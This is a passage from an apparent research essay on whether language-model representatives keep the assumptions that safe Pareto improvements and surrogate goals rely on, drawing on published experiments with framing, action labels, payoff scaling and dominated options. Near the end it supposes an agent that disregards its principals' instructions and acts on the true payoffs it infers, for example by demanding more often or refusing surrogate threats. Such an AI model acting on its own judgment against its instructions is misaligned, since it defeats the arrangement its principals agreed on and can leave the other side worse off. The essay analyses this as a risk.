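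Giving in less often to default threats, the alternative that Oesterheld and colleagues mention, makes the threatener worse off. Suppose Bob's agent lowers its probability of giving in to the advertising threat from 0.6 to 0.55, and its probability of giving in to the surrogate threat falls to 0.56. Alice still prefers the surrogate threat, but her expected gain is now $12, down from $20, so the change is no longer a Pareto improvement. If she overlooks the surrogate goal and makes the advertising threat anyway, the probability that Bob suffers the campaign rises from 40% to 45%.

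## Wording, story and action labels

Suppose two people in separate rooms must each say "heads" or "tails", and both win a prize if they say the same word. The payoffs give neither a reason to prefer one word. When the economist Thomas Schelling put this problem to people, most said "heads". He called an option like this a focal point. It stands out for reasons unrelated to the payoffs, and each player expects the other to notice it too.

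Renaming the actions of a game can create or destroy a focal point without changing any payoffs. Oesterheld and Conitzer set this problem aside by assuming that there is no relevant context. For games that do have such context, they reply that either the isomorphism assumption does not apply or one has to translate the context along with the actions. They do not develop a formal account of context.

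In the Demand Game, such a translation could be simple. Suppose both commissions expect the country whose geologists found the oil to get the desert. If the parliaments replace armies with leaders but keep the geologists in the instructions, the commissions can rely on the same expectation in the transformed game. If the commissions instead choose between tokens numbered 1 and 2, the parliaments also have to explain which token stands for demanding and whose geologists found the oil.

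The reply is harder to apply to a language model, whose whole input is text. We can write a game with its context as (A, u, x), where A is the set of actions, u the payoffs and x everything else in the prompt, including the story, the names and order of the actions, and the layout. Some x is always present, because actions need names and an order. A program can decide whether two payoff tables are isomorphic, but there is no general test for whether a new context x′ faithfully translates x. Defining a translation as faithful whenever the model plays both versions alike would make the assumption true by definition, and the principals would learn nothing from it before observing the model. Whether a rewording is harmless therefore has to be tested by experiment, and the result may differ between models.

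People are sensitive to wording too. *Same Game, Different Story* cites an experiment by Liberman, Samuels and Ross in which participants cooperated more often in a Prisoner's Dilemma called the "Community Game" than in the same game called the "Wall Street Game". The two versions were exactly isomorphic, since only the name differed. Human commissions could therefore also violate the isomorphism assumption if the parliaments gave the transformed game a new name.

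### Focal points among language models

In *GT-HarmBench*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 language models on 1,535 scenarios with two players and two actions each. GPT-5.1 wrote the scenarios from a catalog of AI risks, intending each to fit one of six standard games. In one scenario, a defense minister and a rival state each choose between accepting limits on autonomous weapons and speeding up their deployment. The main version of each scenario describes the payoffs only in words. A second version adds numerical payoffs to the story, and a third gives only a payoff matrix with the labels "Action A" and "Action B". Each model played against a copy of itself, and the main score was how often the two choices produced the highest total payoff.

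In 180 of the scenarios, both players want to choose the same option and do not care which. The models matched 80% of the time on average when they read the stories, and most models matched about 99% of the time when they saw only the matrix. The payoffs in these games do not distinguish the two options, so the models must have relied on the letters or their order, which means that even a bare matrix provides some context. "Action A" seems to work as a focal point much as "heads" does.

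Cobben and colleagues also shuffled the order of the options in these coordination games, this time with numerical payoffs in the story. Only the order changed, so the versions are exactly isomorphic. The models matched in about 85% of cases with the default order, and shuffling lowered this rate by 10.5 percentage points on average. GPT-4o fell from 69% to 52%, which is close to chance, and Qwen3 30B fell by 21 points. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell by only 3 to 6 points.

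The isomorphism assumption would allow some order effects here. Because the two options are interchangeable, both players may switch from one to the other when the order changes, as long as they switch together. A rule such as "take the first option" makes them switch together when both see the options in the same order. If they see the options in different orders, the same rule makes them choose different options.

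In another 141 scenarios, the players want to match but each prefers a different option. Two copies of Claude 4.5 Opus matched in 68% of the stories but in only 11% of the bare matrices, probably because the stories often contain a reason for one side to give way. In a symmetric matrix, two copies of the same model probably reason alike, so each chooses the option it prefers. If so, removing the story took away information that the players had used to coordinate. Principals who replace a familiar dispute with abstract tokens could cause similar failures.

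### From stories to payoff matrices

Adding numbers to a story changes how models play it. Cobben and colleagues found that, on average across the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, the share of scenarios ending in the highest total payoff fell by 10.6 percentage points, while the share ending in a Nash equilibrium rose by 7.7. Most of this change came from the GPT-5 models, Gemini 3 Flash and two small open models, whose scores fell by 15 to 30 points. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B barely changed, and Grok 4.1 Fast moved in the opposite direction.

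Removing the story had larger effects. The next table shows the percentage-point change in how often two copies of a model reached the highest total payoff when they saw the bare matrix instead of the story.

| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | −98 | +2 | +20 |
| GPT-5.2 | −59 | +3 | +9 |
| GPT-5.1 | −44 | +4 | −8 |
| GPT-4o | −50 | +4 | −29 |
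| Gemini 3 Flash | −18 | +2 | +3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −2 | +38 | +17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −76 | −5 | −62 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every model defected more often when the game was presented as a matrix instead of a story. Averaged over the models, mutual defection rose from 32% of the stories to 91% of the matrices. Two copies of Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated in 98% of the stories and in none of the matrices. Grok 4.1 Fast changed little because it already defected in nearly every story.

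The isomorphism assumption applies only to games without strictly dominated actions, so it does not directly cover this game, where cooperation is strictly dominated. Representatives who satisfied both of Oesterheld and Conitzer's assumptions would defect in the story as well as in the matrix. Models that cooperate in the stories either violate the elimination assumption or give weight to something that the payoffs leave out. The second explanation is plausible for many of these scenarios. The story about autonomous weapons, for example, mentions accidental escalation and public fear of uncontrollable technology. A model that gives weight to such harms has reasons to cooperate in the story that are absent from the matrix.

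Chicken is the closest of the six games to the Demand Game, because each player wants to insist but would rather back down than clash. For more than half of the models, removing the story changed the score in Chicken by at most five points. The score can miss important changes, because in many Chicken scenarios the total payoff is the same whether one player backs down or both do. But for most of these models, the share of outcomes in which exactly one player backed down also changed by at most five points. The side that backed down could still have changed, and opposite changes in individual scenarios could cancel out in averages over 379 scenarios.

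These changes can be compared with the inconsistency that an SPI tolerates. In a subset of six models, 6% of the Chicken stories ended in a clash. If the Demand Game with a war payoff of −5 ended in war that often, each country would gain 0.36 from perfectly matched play, and the general bound would allow a total variation distance of 0.18. A change of a few points is well within this bound, but the 38-point change for Grok 4.1 Fast exceeds it. Because the change in any one score is only a lower limit on the total variation distance, these results can show that a model is too inconsistent, but not that it is consistent enough.

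In the Stag Hunt, each player chooses between a safe action and a cooperative one that yields more if the other player also cooperates. Without the story, Claude 4.5 Opus reached the best outcome more often and Llama 3.3 70B much less often. A principal who knows only that bare matrices make models defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma therefore could not predict what they do in the Stag Hunt.

The versions are only approximately isomorphic. The stories rank the outcomes in words, while the matrices also show how far apart the payoffs are. In Chicken, for example, how often a player should risk a clash depends on how much worse the clash is than backing down. Some of the changes may be sensible reactions to this extra information. They are not random scatter, though. When Cobben and colleagues ran 13 of the models five times on 278 of the stories, each model's overall score had a standard deviation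 of only 1.6 points, and 92% of the draws matched the most common result for the scenario.

### Business partners and friends

In 2024, Lorè and Heydari published one of the first experiments on story framing. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 play four games, told each game through five different stories, and ran each combination 300 times. These models are now several generations old, but the effects were large enough to explain why later researchers took framing sensitivity seriously. Around the same time, Akata and colleagues studied how language models play repeated games.

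*Same Game, Different Story* reanalyzes results from two of Lorè and Heydari's stories, a business meeting between chief executives and a conversation between friends. Its figures are partly reconstructed because the benchmark's designers had no data on individual trials. They read the cooperation rates off published charts and converted them to approximate counts out of 300. The table shows the reconstructed rates, with the business story first.

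| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Delight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9% → 32% | 13% → 34% | 17% → 34% | 19% → 43% |
| GPT-4 | 0% → 99% | 0% → 99% | 82% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| LLaMa-2 | 3% → 91% | 14% → 93% | 57% → 100% | 86% → 100% |

On average, cooperation was 44 points higher among friends. The benchmark also reports a deliberately cautious version with every effect cut by 30%, lowering the average to 31 points. This cut is a stress test, not an estimate of the reading error. Every difference in the table is zero or favors cooperation, and random variation over 300 runs could not take GPT-4 from 0% to 99%.

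A change of this size in Chicken would break the outcome correspondence that an SPI needs. Suppose two agents like GPT-4 read the original Demand Game described as a talk between friends. Both almost always refrain, and each country expects a payoff of about 1. If Aliceland's agent then reads the transformed game described as a business negotiation, while Bobbesia's agent still reads the friends version, Aliceland's agent always demands and Bobbesia's almost always refrains. Bobbesia's expected payoff falls to about 0.

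Both stories have the same actions and payoffs, so they meet the benchmark's definition of payoff equivalence. But the friends in the story are looking for a compromise, which gives a reader some reason to care about the other player's payoff. A model that adopts this attitude could play the two versions differently while acting consistently with its own preferences. It makes little difference to the principals whether this counts as an error, because if the story changes what the representative wants, the transformed game no longer has the payoffs they intended.

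GPT-3.5 changed the least of the three models, mostly because it rarely cooperated in either story. It also cooperated in less than half of the runs of Prisoner's Delight, where cooperating is the better action whatever the other player does. A model can therefore look consistent without playing well, and a model that ignored the game could be perfectly consistent.

### Rewording the instructions

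In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) changed a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma in ways less noticeable than the difference between a business meeting and a chat among friends. In each round, the players got 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 point each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the cooperator got 0. Each model played against a copy of itself in 30 runs per version.

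The standard instructions name the game and call the actions "Cooperate" and "Defect". A moral version leaves out the game's name and presents the choice as cooperating fairly or exploiting the other person. A third version describes cooperation as safer but vulnerable, and defection as riskier but potentially more rewarding. Ye and colleagues also gave the models a persona, written as a short paragraph, a bulleted list or a table, with instructions to maximize their long-term payoff, look for patterns to exploit in the opponent's behavior and stay competitive. The table below shows how each change affected the cooperation rate, in percentage points.

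| Change | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard to moral wording | +19.3 | +0.8 | −9.0 | +2.2 |
| Standard to risk wording | +4.7 | +3.3 | −7.5 | −6.7 |
| Persona from paragraph to list | −75.2 | −77.7 | −35.7 | −1.3 |
| Persona from paragraph to table | −1.2 | −14.3 | −36.0 | −7.7 |

The moral wording clearly made GPT-5.2 cooperate more often. Its effect on DeepSeek V3.2 was small but statistically significant. With only 30 runs, the other two differences in the first row could be due to chance. The risk wording had small but significant effects on Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, in opposite directions. One model's reaction to a new wording is thus weak evidence of how another will react.

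All three versions have the same payoffs, but their wording is not neutral. The label "Exploit" implies that an action is wrong, and the moral version also leaves out the name "Prisoner's Dilemma", which may remind a model of what it has read about that game. The risk version is partly misleading because it describes defection as riskier, although the lowest payoff in a round is 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. A model that relies more on the description than on the payoffs would therefore misjudge its options.

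For most models, the layout of the persona mattered much more than the wording of the game. GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of rounds when the persona was written as a paragraph and in 23.0% when it was written as a list. Each player scored almost 1.5 fewer points per round with the list. All four models cooperated less with the list, so the change in layout did more than add noise. The two texts are nearly the same, but the list gives "Stay strategic and competitive" its own line, while the paragraph ends with a clause about staying competitive. The extra emphasis may explain part of the difference.

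Playing against a copy can also hide large changes in cooperation. GPT-5.2 cooperated about equally often with the paragraph and the table when it faced itself. Ye and colleagues also had it play against four fixed strategies: always cooperating, always defecting, choosing at random and copying the opponent's last move. Against these, switching between the paragraph and the table changed its cooperation rate by 59 points on average. The list had a larger effect when the model faced itself, changing its cooperation rate by 75 points, compared with an average of 27 points against the fixed strategies.

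A change that transforms one model's behavior can leave another's almost unaffected, so an audit of one model does not carry over to the next. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) argued this from earlier results in the same games, in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*. They wrote about researchers who use language models to simulate people, but the argument applies equally to a principal who wants to replace one model with another after checking an SPI.

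### A preference for particular letters

Researchers often call the actions A and B to avoid suggestive names. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found that these letters can also affect a model's choice. They had models play 1,000 repeated games with random payoffs against opponents who followed a fixed strategy. They estimated each model's prediction of its opponent's play from the model's internal activations, then calculated the best reply to that prediction.

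Llama 3.1 70B often chose the best reply with a probability above 0.9 when it was A, but with a much lower and widely varying probability when it was B. Sobotka and colleagues switched the order to test whether the model was favoring the first option on the list, and it still favored A when B came first. The two versions differ only in order and the payoffs are random, so this is a systematic shift toward the letter A that is unrelated to the game.

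The effect on an SPI depends on how the principals assign the letters. If "demand" is A in the original game and B in the transformed game, a representative with this preference will demand less often in the transformed game. If the letters stay the same, the preference affects both games in the same direction, and its effects may roughly cancel out. The worst case is when only one side's letters change, because the other side's agent then gains an advantage for no strategic reason.

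The letters seem to affect the models' choices more than their understanding of the game. When Sobotka and colleagues replaced A and B with Z and Y, the models estimated the opponent's strategy about as accurately as before. Stating the estimate in the prompt made the choices between A and B more balanced. The models apparently had the relevant information but did not reliably use it when they had to reply with a single letter.

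The results of Cobben and colleagues include what looks like an extreme case. With bare matrices, two copies of Llama 3.2 3B nearly always matched in coordination games, defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma and chose the safe action in the Stag Hunt. In 28 simple games where both players have the same favorite outcome, they never reached that outcome, although they had always reached it in the stories. This pattern fits a model that gives the same letter almost regardless of the payoffs.

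### Effects of scoring

Some measured sensitivity may come from how researchers score answers they can't read. Ye and colleagues counted an answer as defection if they could not identify an action after one retry. Cobben and colleagues counted unreadable answers as failures to reach the best outcome. If one wording leads to more unreadable answers than another, these rules can make the model look less cooperative under that wording.

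Unreadable answers can't explain the largest effects of removing the story. In the bare Prisoner's Dilemma, Claude 4.5 Opus's rate of mutual defection rose by 99 points while mutual cooperation fell by 98, and unreadable answers would not have increased defection. They can't explain Llama 3.2 3B's failures either, because they would also have lowered its nearly perfect score in the coordination games.

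The required answer format can affect a model's choice even when every answer is readable. Sobotka and colleagues asked for only a single letter, so most of their models had to choose without writing out their reasoning. The preference for A may partly result from this restriction. A principal can remove the restriction by letting the representative reason first. But a model that cooperates because a story describes serious harm may do so however long it reasons.

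### Newer and more capable models

Sensitivity to order and letters seems to shrink as models improve. In the coordination games of Cobben and colleagues, shuffling the options lowered GPT-4o's score by almost 18 points, but lowered the scores of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 by only 3 to 6. Sobotka and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 mini, which answered without reasoning first, still had a letter preference, although it favored B instead of A. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason before answering, mostly lost the preference. In its reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated its expectations about the opponent before choosing, which served much the same purpose as the explicit estimates in their prompts for other models.

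There is no similar trend for stories. In the reconstructed data, the story changed the choices of the more capable GPT-4 much more than those of GPT-3.5. Among the newer models, replacing the story with the bare matrix lowered mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma by 50 points for GPT-4o, 44 for GPT-5.1 and 59 for GPT-5.2. Claude 4.5 Opus, which had the best overall score on GT-HarmBench, changed the most. Newer models have become more predictable in the bare matrix, where GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus almost always defect, while GPT-4o still cooperates with itself 29% of the time. In the stories, models still differ widely, with mutual cooperation ranging from 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

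This difference makes sense if order and letters cause mistakes while stories give the model reasons to choose differently. Better reasoning should help a model ignore an irrelevant letter. It should also help the model notice that an arms race endangers people who do not appear in the payoff table, and a developer may well have trained it to care about them. So greater capability alone is no reason to expect the effects of stories to disappear.

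There is still little evidence on newer models. None of these experiments tests the strongest models of late 2026, and most use games with only two actions. The number of actions may matter. Sobotka and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 mini failed to choose the best reply to its own stated expectations in 8.5% of trials when each player had two actions, and in 28.1% when each had three. The Demand Game gives each representative four actions.

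## Payoff scale and dominated options

An SPI may also change the payoffs and the list of actions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's token game for Chicken changes both. It halves each payoff and then adds 2.5. It also omits Player 2's option to concede, which gives Player 1 a payoff of 8 and Player 2 a payoff of 0 whatever Player 1 does. In the table, Player 1's payoff comes first.

| Outcome | Original game | Token game | How the players produce the token payoffs |
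|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | A lottery: a real clash with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| Only Player 1 dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 2 concedes and Player 1 pays 3 |
| Only Player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 2 concedes and Player 1 pays 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 2 concedes and Player 1 pays 4 |

Swerving always gives Player 2 a higher payoff than conceding. But conceding produces the largest total payoff in the game, and the side payments let both players share it.

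### Why rescaling should not matter

A rational player chooses the action with the highest average payoff, given what it believes about the opponent. If every payoff u becomes λu + c, with λ positive, the averages change in the same way, so the action that was best under a given belief is still best under that belief. Best replies and equilibria therefore stay the same.

Suppose the opponent dares with probability q. Swerving then beats daring by 12q − 2 in the original game and by 6q − 1 in the token game. Both expressions are zero at q = 1/6, so in both games a rational player dares if q is below 1/6 and swerves if it is above. In the mixed Nash equilibrium of each game, both players dare with probability 1/6.

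Many SPIs, including this one, shrink the differences between payoffs. The token game keeps a player's best payoff at 5. If a rescaling leaves the best payoff unchanged and lowers none of the others, λ can be at most 1. λ can also differ between players. In another example by Sauerberg and Oesterheld, the token game halves the differences between Player 1's payoffs and leaves Player 2's payoffs unchanged. The Demand Game avoids the issue because the commissions in its instructions have the same numbers as before.

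### Agents that err less when more is at stake

Real agents make mistakes, and they may make fewer of them when mistakes cost more. Economists often model this with logit choice, in which the probability of an action a is

P(a) = exp(s · U(a)) / Σ exp(s · U(b)),

where U is the expected payoff, the sum runs over all available actions b, and s measures the agent's sensitivity to payoffs. With s = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as s grows it approaches perfect rationality. Adding a constant to all payoffs has no effect, but halving them is equivalent to halving s. The next table applies this model with s = 1 to Chicken without the option to concede.

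| | Original game | Token game |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage of swerving if the opponent dares with probability 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Probability that a logit chooser then dares | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Probability of daring when both are logit choosers in equilibrium | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Probability of daring in the mixed Nash equilibrium | 0.17 | 0.17 |

In a logit equilibrium, each player's choice probabilities are a logit response to the other's. The difference between the games is smaller in this equilibrium because an opponent who dares more often makes daring less attractive.

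Both players still gain from this SPI even though they change how often they dare. In logit equilibrium, each player's expected payoff is about 2.2 in the original game and 3.4 in the token game, compared with 3.6 if both dared as often as before. Real clashes also fall from 6.5% of games to 3.9%, because fewer than half of the clashes in the token game lead to a real one.

Some evidence suggests that language models are less reliable when the options are close in value. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) offered models pairs of options in both orders. When one option was better in every respect, the models always chose it. When each option had some advantage, position alone decided 14% of the comparisons, and when the two were equally good, it decided 42%. This fits logit choice, but also a model that judges differences relative to the size of the numbers. Rescaling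 the payoffs would not change such a model's choices.

Even a perfectly rational agent can react to the scale if it cares about something that does not change with the payoffs. Suppose an agent dislikes daring itself as much as it dislikes losing 1 point. In the original game, it still dares if it expects the opponent to dare less than 1/12 of the time. In the token game, where all the other differences are half as large, it never has a reason to dare. Halving the payoffs makes this agent more cautious, whereas it makes the logit chooser bolder.

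*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) proves a related result about learning agents that use fixed-value tokens to encourage cooperation. With Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, one such mechanism needs a token worth at least 1. If all payoffs double, it needs a token worth at least 2, so a token that used to sustain cooperation may no longer be enough.

### Experiments with rescaled payoffs

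In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025), language models played a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with penalties as payoffs, all multiplied by 0.1, 1 or 10. At the standard scale, each player gets a penalty of 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator gets 10. GPT-4o defected more as the penalties shrank, Mistral Large defected less, and Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no clear pattern. The games were in English and Vietnamese. In Vietnamese at the smallest scale, Claude seemed to misread the task and try to maximize its penalties.

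*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* describes a later, much larger version run by many of the same researchers. It covers ten scaling factors between 0.01 and 1,000, five languages and 200,000 decisions by five newer models, each playing against a copy of itself. The table gives each model's lowest and highest cooperation rate across the ten factors. The other columns show how the rate changed, in percentage points, each time the payoffs were halved, as in the Chicken example.

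| Model | Lowest | Highest | 10 to 5 | 2 to 1 | 1 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | −1 | +1 | −3 | −6 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | +5 | −6 | +2 | +5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | −6 | +6 | +3 | +7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% | 0 | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | −2 | −10 | −18 | +19 |

Each rate has a margin of error of roughly three to five points, so many of the smaller changes could be due to chance. Across all ten factors, though, every model varied more than chance can explain. Grok's cooperation rate also changed too irregularly to be a smooth response to stakes. It fell from 81% to 63% when the factor dropped from 1 to 0.5, then returned to 82% at 0.25. It was 88% at a factor of 10, 65% at 100 and 87% at 1,000. Grok may be reacting to particular numbers, in which case its behavior at two scales would be of little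 use in predicting its behavior at a third.

Logit choice does not explain these results well. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, larger payoffs should make a logit chooser defect more reliably, but Grok and GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated much more at most of the larger scales than at the smallest. The researchers also compared the models with a simulated population whose members copy more successful players, more reliably when payoff differences are large. From the smallest scale to the largest, the share of unconditional defectors in the simulation rose from 27% to 100%, while the share of language-model players that most resembled unconditional defectors fell from 44% to 28%.

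The scale also changed how the models responded to the instruction in each prompt, which told them they were either cooperative or selfish. At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more when told they were cooperative, as one would expect, while Qwen and Grok cooperated more under the selfish instruction at every scale. The game's story is a criminal interrogation, so Qwen and Grok may have taken "cooperative" to mean helping the police. If a principal tells an agent how tough to be, rescaling the payoffs could change the effect of that instruction.

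Language also mattered. Grok's cooperation rate ranged from 14% to 100% in English, while Qwen's varied by only 8 points in French. Differences between languages are hard to interpret because the Arabic and Chinese prompts described penalties but told the models to maximize a reward.

The size of the penalties seems to affect cooperation beyond any effect of how the numbers are formatted. Writing the same penalties with three decimal places instead of two changed Gemini's cooperation rate by about one point, whereas raising the scale factor from 0.1 to 1 changed it by almost ten. The effect does not depend on a long history of play, since Grok's cooperation rate already varied by 76 points across the scales in the first round, when the models had seen only the instructions.

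For an SPI, it also matters whether both sides change together. The average gap between the two players' scores, adjusted for scale, did not change with the size of the payoffs. This is mildly reassuring, since drift does most harm when it favors one side. But each model played a copy of itself, so principals who use different models could not rely on this result.

The isomorphism assumption does not cover the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) used a more suitable game, a version of matching pennies in which one player wins more when the two choices match and the other wins more when they differ. Six recent models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, played it once per conversation with a base prize of $10, $100 or $1,000. A tenfold increase in all prizes changed no model's average choice by more than 4.4 points.

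Individual versions of the game showed larger changes. Gemma 4, answering without reasoning first, chose one action 21%, 40% and 25% of the time as the prizes rose. Models that reasoned first often gave the same answer almost every time, which could hide a modest change in how strongly they favored it. Even so, Foster's results are much more encouraging than those from the Prisoner's Dilemma. His models were newer, his prompts had no story or persona, and all his prizes were whole dollar amounts, while the largest effects in the earlier experiment occurred at or below the standard scale. Principals may therefore do better avoiding fractions or showing the agents the original numbers.

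### Tests that change more than the scale

Some tests of whether a model plays consistently across versions of "the same game" use versions that are not isomorphic. Hua, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Game-theoretic LLM*, gave Claude 3 Opus versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt with altered payoffs but the same Nash equilibria. In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 300 each and mutual defection 1 each, while a lone defector gets 301 and a lone cooperator 0. Mutual defection was much less common than with the standard payoffs, and Hua and colleagues concluded that the model was either not consistently rational or strongly influenced by irrational factors.

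The altered game is not a rescaling of the standard one, because it changes the ratios between payoff differences. In the standard game, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting against a cooperator gains a player 2 points and lowers the other player's payoff by 3. In the altered game, it gains 1 point and lowers the other's payoff by 300. A player that gives the other's payoff 1% of the weight of its own would therefore defect against a cooperator in the standard game and cooperate in the altered one. Cooperation still conflicts with the elimination assumption, but the change in behavior between versions is not evidence against the isomorphism assumption.

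The two altered Stag Hunts differ in a similar way. In one, cooperating is better if the other player cooperates with probability above 1/300, and in the other the threshold is 1/103. Isomorphic games would have the same threshold, so these two are not isomorphic, and a purely selfish and rational player could choose differently in them because the thresholds differ.

Foster also raised only one player's prize for matching on a particular action, which leaves that player's equilibrium strategy at 50–50. But when this prize was eight times the base amount, the models that reasoned chose the action at least 95% of the time. In an earlier experiment, 96% of human subjects did the same. This behavior departs from equilibrium but doesn't violate outcome correspondence, because the games with different prizes are not isomorphic.

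### Removing a dominated option

An agent can violate the first half of the elimination assumption by sometimes playing a strictly dominated action, and still satisfy the second half because deleting that action does not change how it chooses among the others. Suppose Player 2 is a logit chooser with s = 1 and expects Player 1 to dare with probability 0.3. If the dominated action, conceding, is available, Player 2 chooses it 7% of the time. Deleting it does not change Player 2's odds of daring versus swerving.

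Such mistakes matter to Player 1, who gets 8 whenever Player 2 concedes. Suppose both players dare 30% of the time in the token game, and also in the original game whenever Player 2 does not concede. Player 1 then expects 3.46 in the token game, but only 1.92 in the original if Player 2 never concedes. If Player 2 concedes more than about a quarter of the time in the original game, Player 1 is better off playing that one. It would be odd for Player 2 to concede that often by mistake, but a model might concede for other reasons. In experiments by Cobben and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Opus chose the dominated action in nearly every Prisoner's Dilemma story.

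Equilibrium theory mostly supports deleting dominated actions. *Dominated Actions in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) proves that every equilibrium of the reduced game extends to one of the original, even in games with several moves and hidden information. But a dominated action can affect which equilibrium seems most reasonable. *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection* (2025) describes a game in which every combination of actions is a reasonable solution. Adding a strictly dominated action to that game leaves only one equilibrium that avoids weakly dominated actions.

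An added action can change a player's choice by breaking a tie. Suppose a player is indifferent between Top and Bottom, and the opponent gains a terrible action against which Top does better than Bottom. If the player thinks the opponent might choose that action by accident, the player now prefers Top. The elimination assumption requires the player to ignore this possibility.

People also respond to dominated options when no opponent is involved. If a third option is clearly worse than A but not clearly worse than B, people tend to choose A more often. Psychologists call this the attraction effect, and the third option a decoy. Conceding in Chicken is structured like a decoy because it is always worse than swerving, but better than daring if Player 1 dares. If Player 2 were subject to the attraction effect, the option to concede would make swerving more appealing, and removing it would make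 Player 2 dare more often. Player 1 has no such option, so the shift would favor Player 2. The Demand Game has no such decoy, because both unarmed actions are worse than both armed ones.

### Decoys and added options in language models

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, the models never chose a dominated option, which supports the first half of the elimination assumption, at least for simple choices without an opponent. This result doesn't show whether a dominated option affects the choice among the others. Tests of cognitive bias in language models, such as the one in *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation* (2025), include decoy questions, but these also involve no opponent.

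The most careful evidence on added options comes from text classification. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) studied Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option in a list. They had it label bank customers' questions and other short texts, and measured the odds between the right label and the strongest wrong one. For texts on which Jev was uncertain, adding any third option shifted these odds. Even an unrelated option that received at most 0.1% of the probability shifted them enough to turn an even choice into about 55–45. With 255 options, the typical shift would turn an even choice into about 73–27.

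Jev does not write text, so it is not much like a negotiating agent. For comparison, Rajput and colleagues tested a small Qwen language model that read the full list of options in its prompt. Adding a single option typically shifted the model's odds enough to turn an even choice into a split between 67–33 and 75–25. This model had not been trained to follow instructions, and larger models may well be steadier.

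In Jev, adding an option similar to the wrong label took probability from that label, and adding one similar to the right label had no clear effect, unlike the human attraction effect. Because none of the added options was dominated in the game-theoretic sense, the results can indicate how large a shift removing the option to concede might cause, but not its direction. If the largest average shift in the Qwen model made Player 2 more likely to dare in the token game, a rate of 30% would become 57%. With both players otherwise in the logit equilibrium, Player 1's expected payoff would be about 2.7, still more than the 2.2 in the original game.

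Oesterheld and Conitzer's assumptions do not cover duplicate actions. When Rajput and colleagues added a paraphrase of the wrong label, that label's share rose only from 34% to 36%, counting both versions, though the two did not split it equally. Adding a second military option to the Demand Game might similarly leave the total probability of demanding almost unchanged.

No published experiment seems to have given a language model the same game with and without a strictly dominated action and compared its choices among the remaining actions. The second half of the elimination assumption is therefore untested for such agents in the setting where SPIs rely on it. Deleting an action could change a model's choices even if the model never picks that action, because the game becomes smaller. GPT-5.4 mini, for example, chose less reliably with three actions than with two.

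## Playing differently because conflict has become cheaper

Outcome correspondence can fail even without a framing effect, because an agent may understand the actual stakes and act on them despite its instructions. In the Demand Game, the parliaments tell their commissions to treat a clash of leaders as if it were war, but everybody knows that nobody dies in such a clash. If a commission demands more often for this reason, it is responding to its country's real interests and hasn't been misled by the wording.

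This is tempting because demanding with a leader strictly dominates refraining under the true payoffs, though not under the payoffs in the instructions. Under the true payoffs, demanding gives a country 2 instead of 1 when the other side refrains, and 1 instead of 0 when the other side demands.

If both commissions act on the true payoffs, they always demand and each country gets 1. That is still more than each country's default expected payoff of 0.46 in the earlier example, where the war payoff was −5. But a country whose rival would have backed down gets 1 instead of 2. If only Alice's commission acts on the true payoffs, while Bob's still demands 30% of the time, Bobbesia's expected payoff is 0.3, and it would have been better off without the SPI.

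Better wording does not remove this incentive, and a more capable agent is more likely to notice it. The incentive is absent in Sauerberg and Oesterheld's token game for Chicken because the true payoffs there are a rescaled version of the original ones, so best replies stay the same. Decisions outside the game may still change. For example, someone who would have avoided a dispute when a clash was worth −9 might enter it when a clash is worth −2.

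### An agent that knows its user is safe

Surrogate goals can't rely on such rescaling, because carrying out a surrogate threat does the user no harm. Oesterheld and colleagues worry that a model may be less likely to give in if it knows the threat is a surrogate one. In the earlier example, Bob loses $100 if his agent gives in and leaves the market, but nothing if it refuses and Alice burns her money. An agent that looks only at Bob's losses will therefore refuse every surrogate threat.

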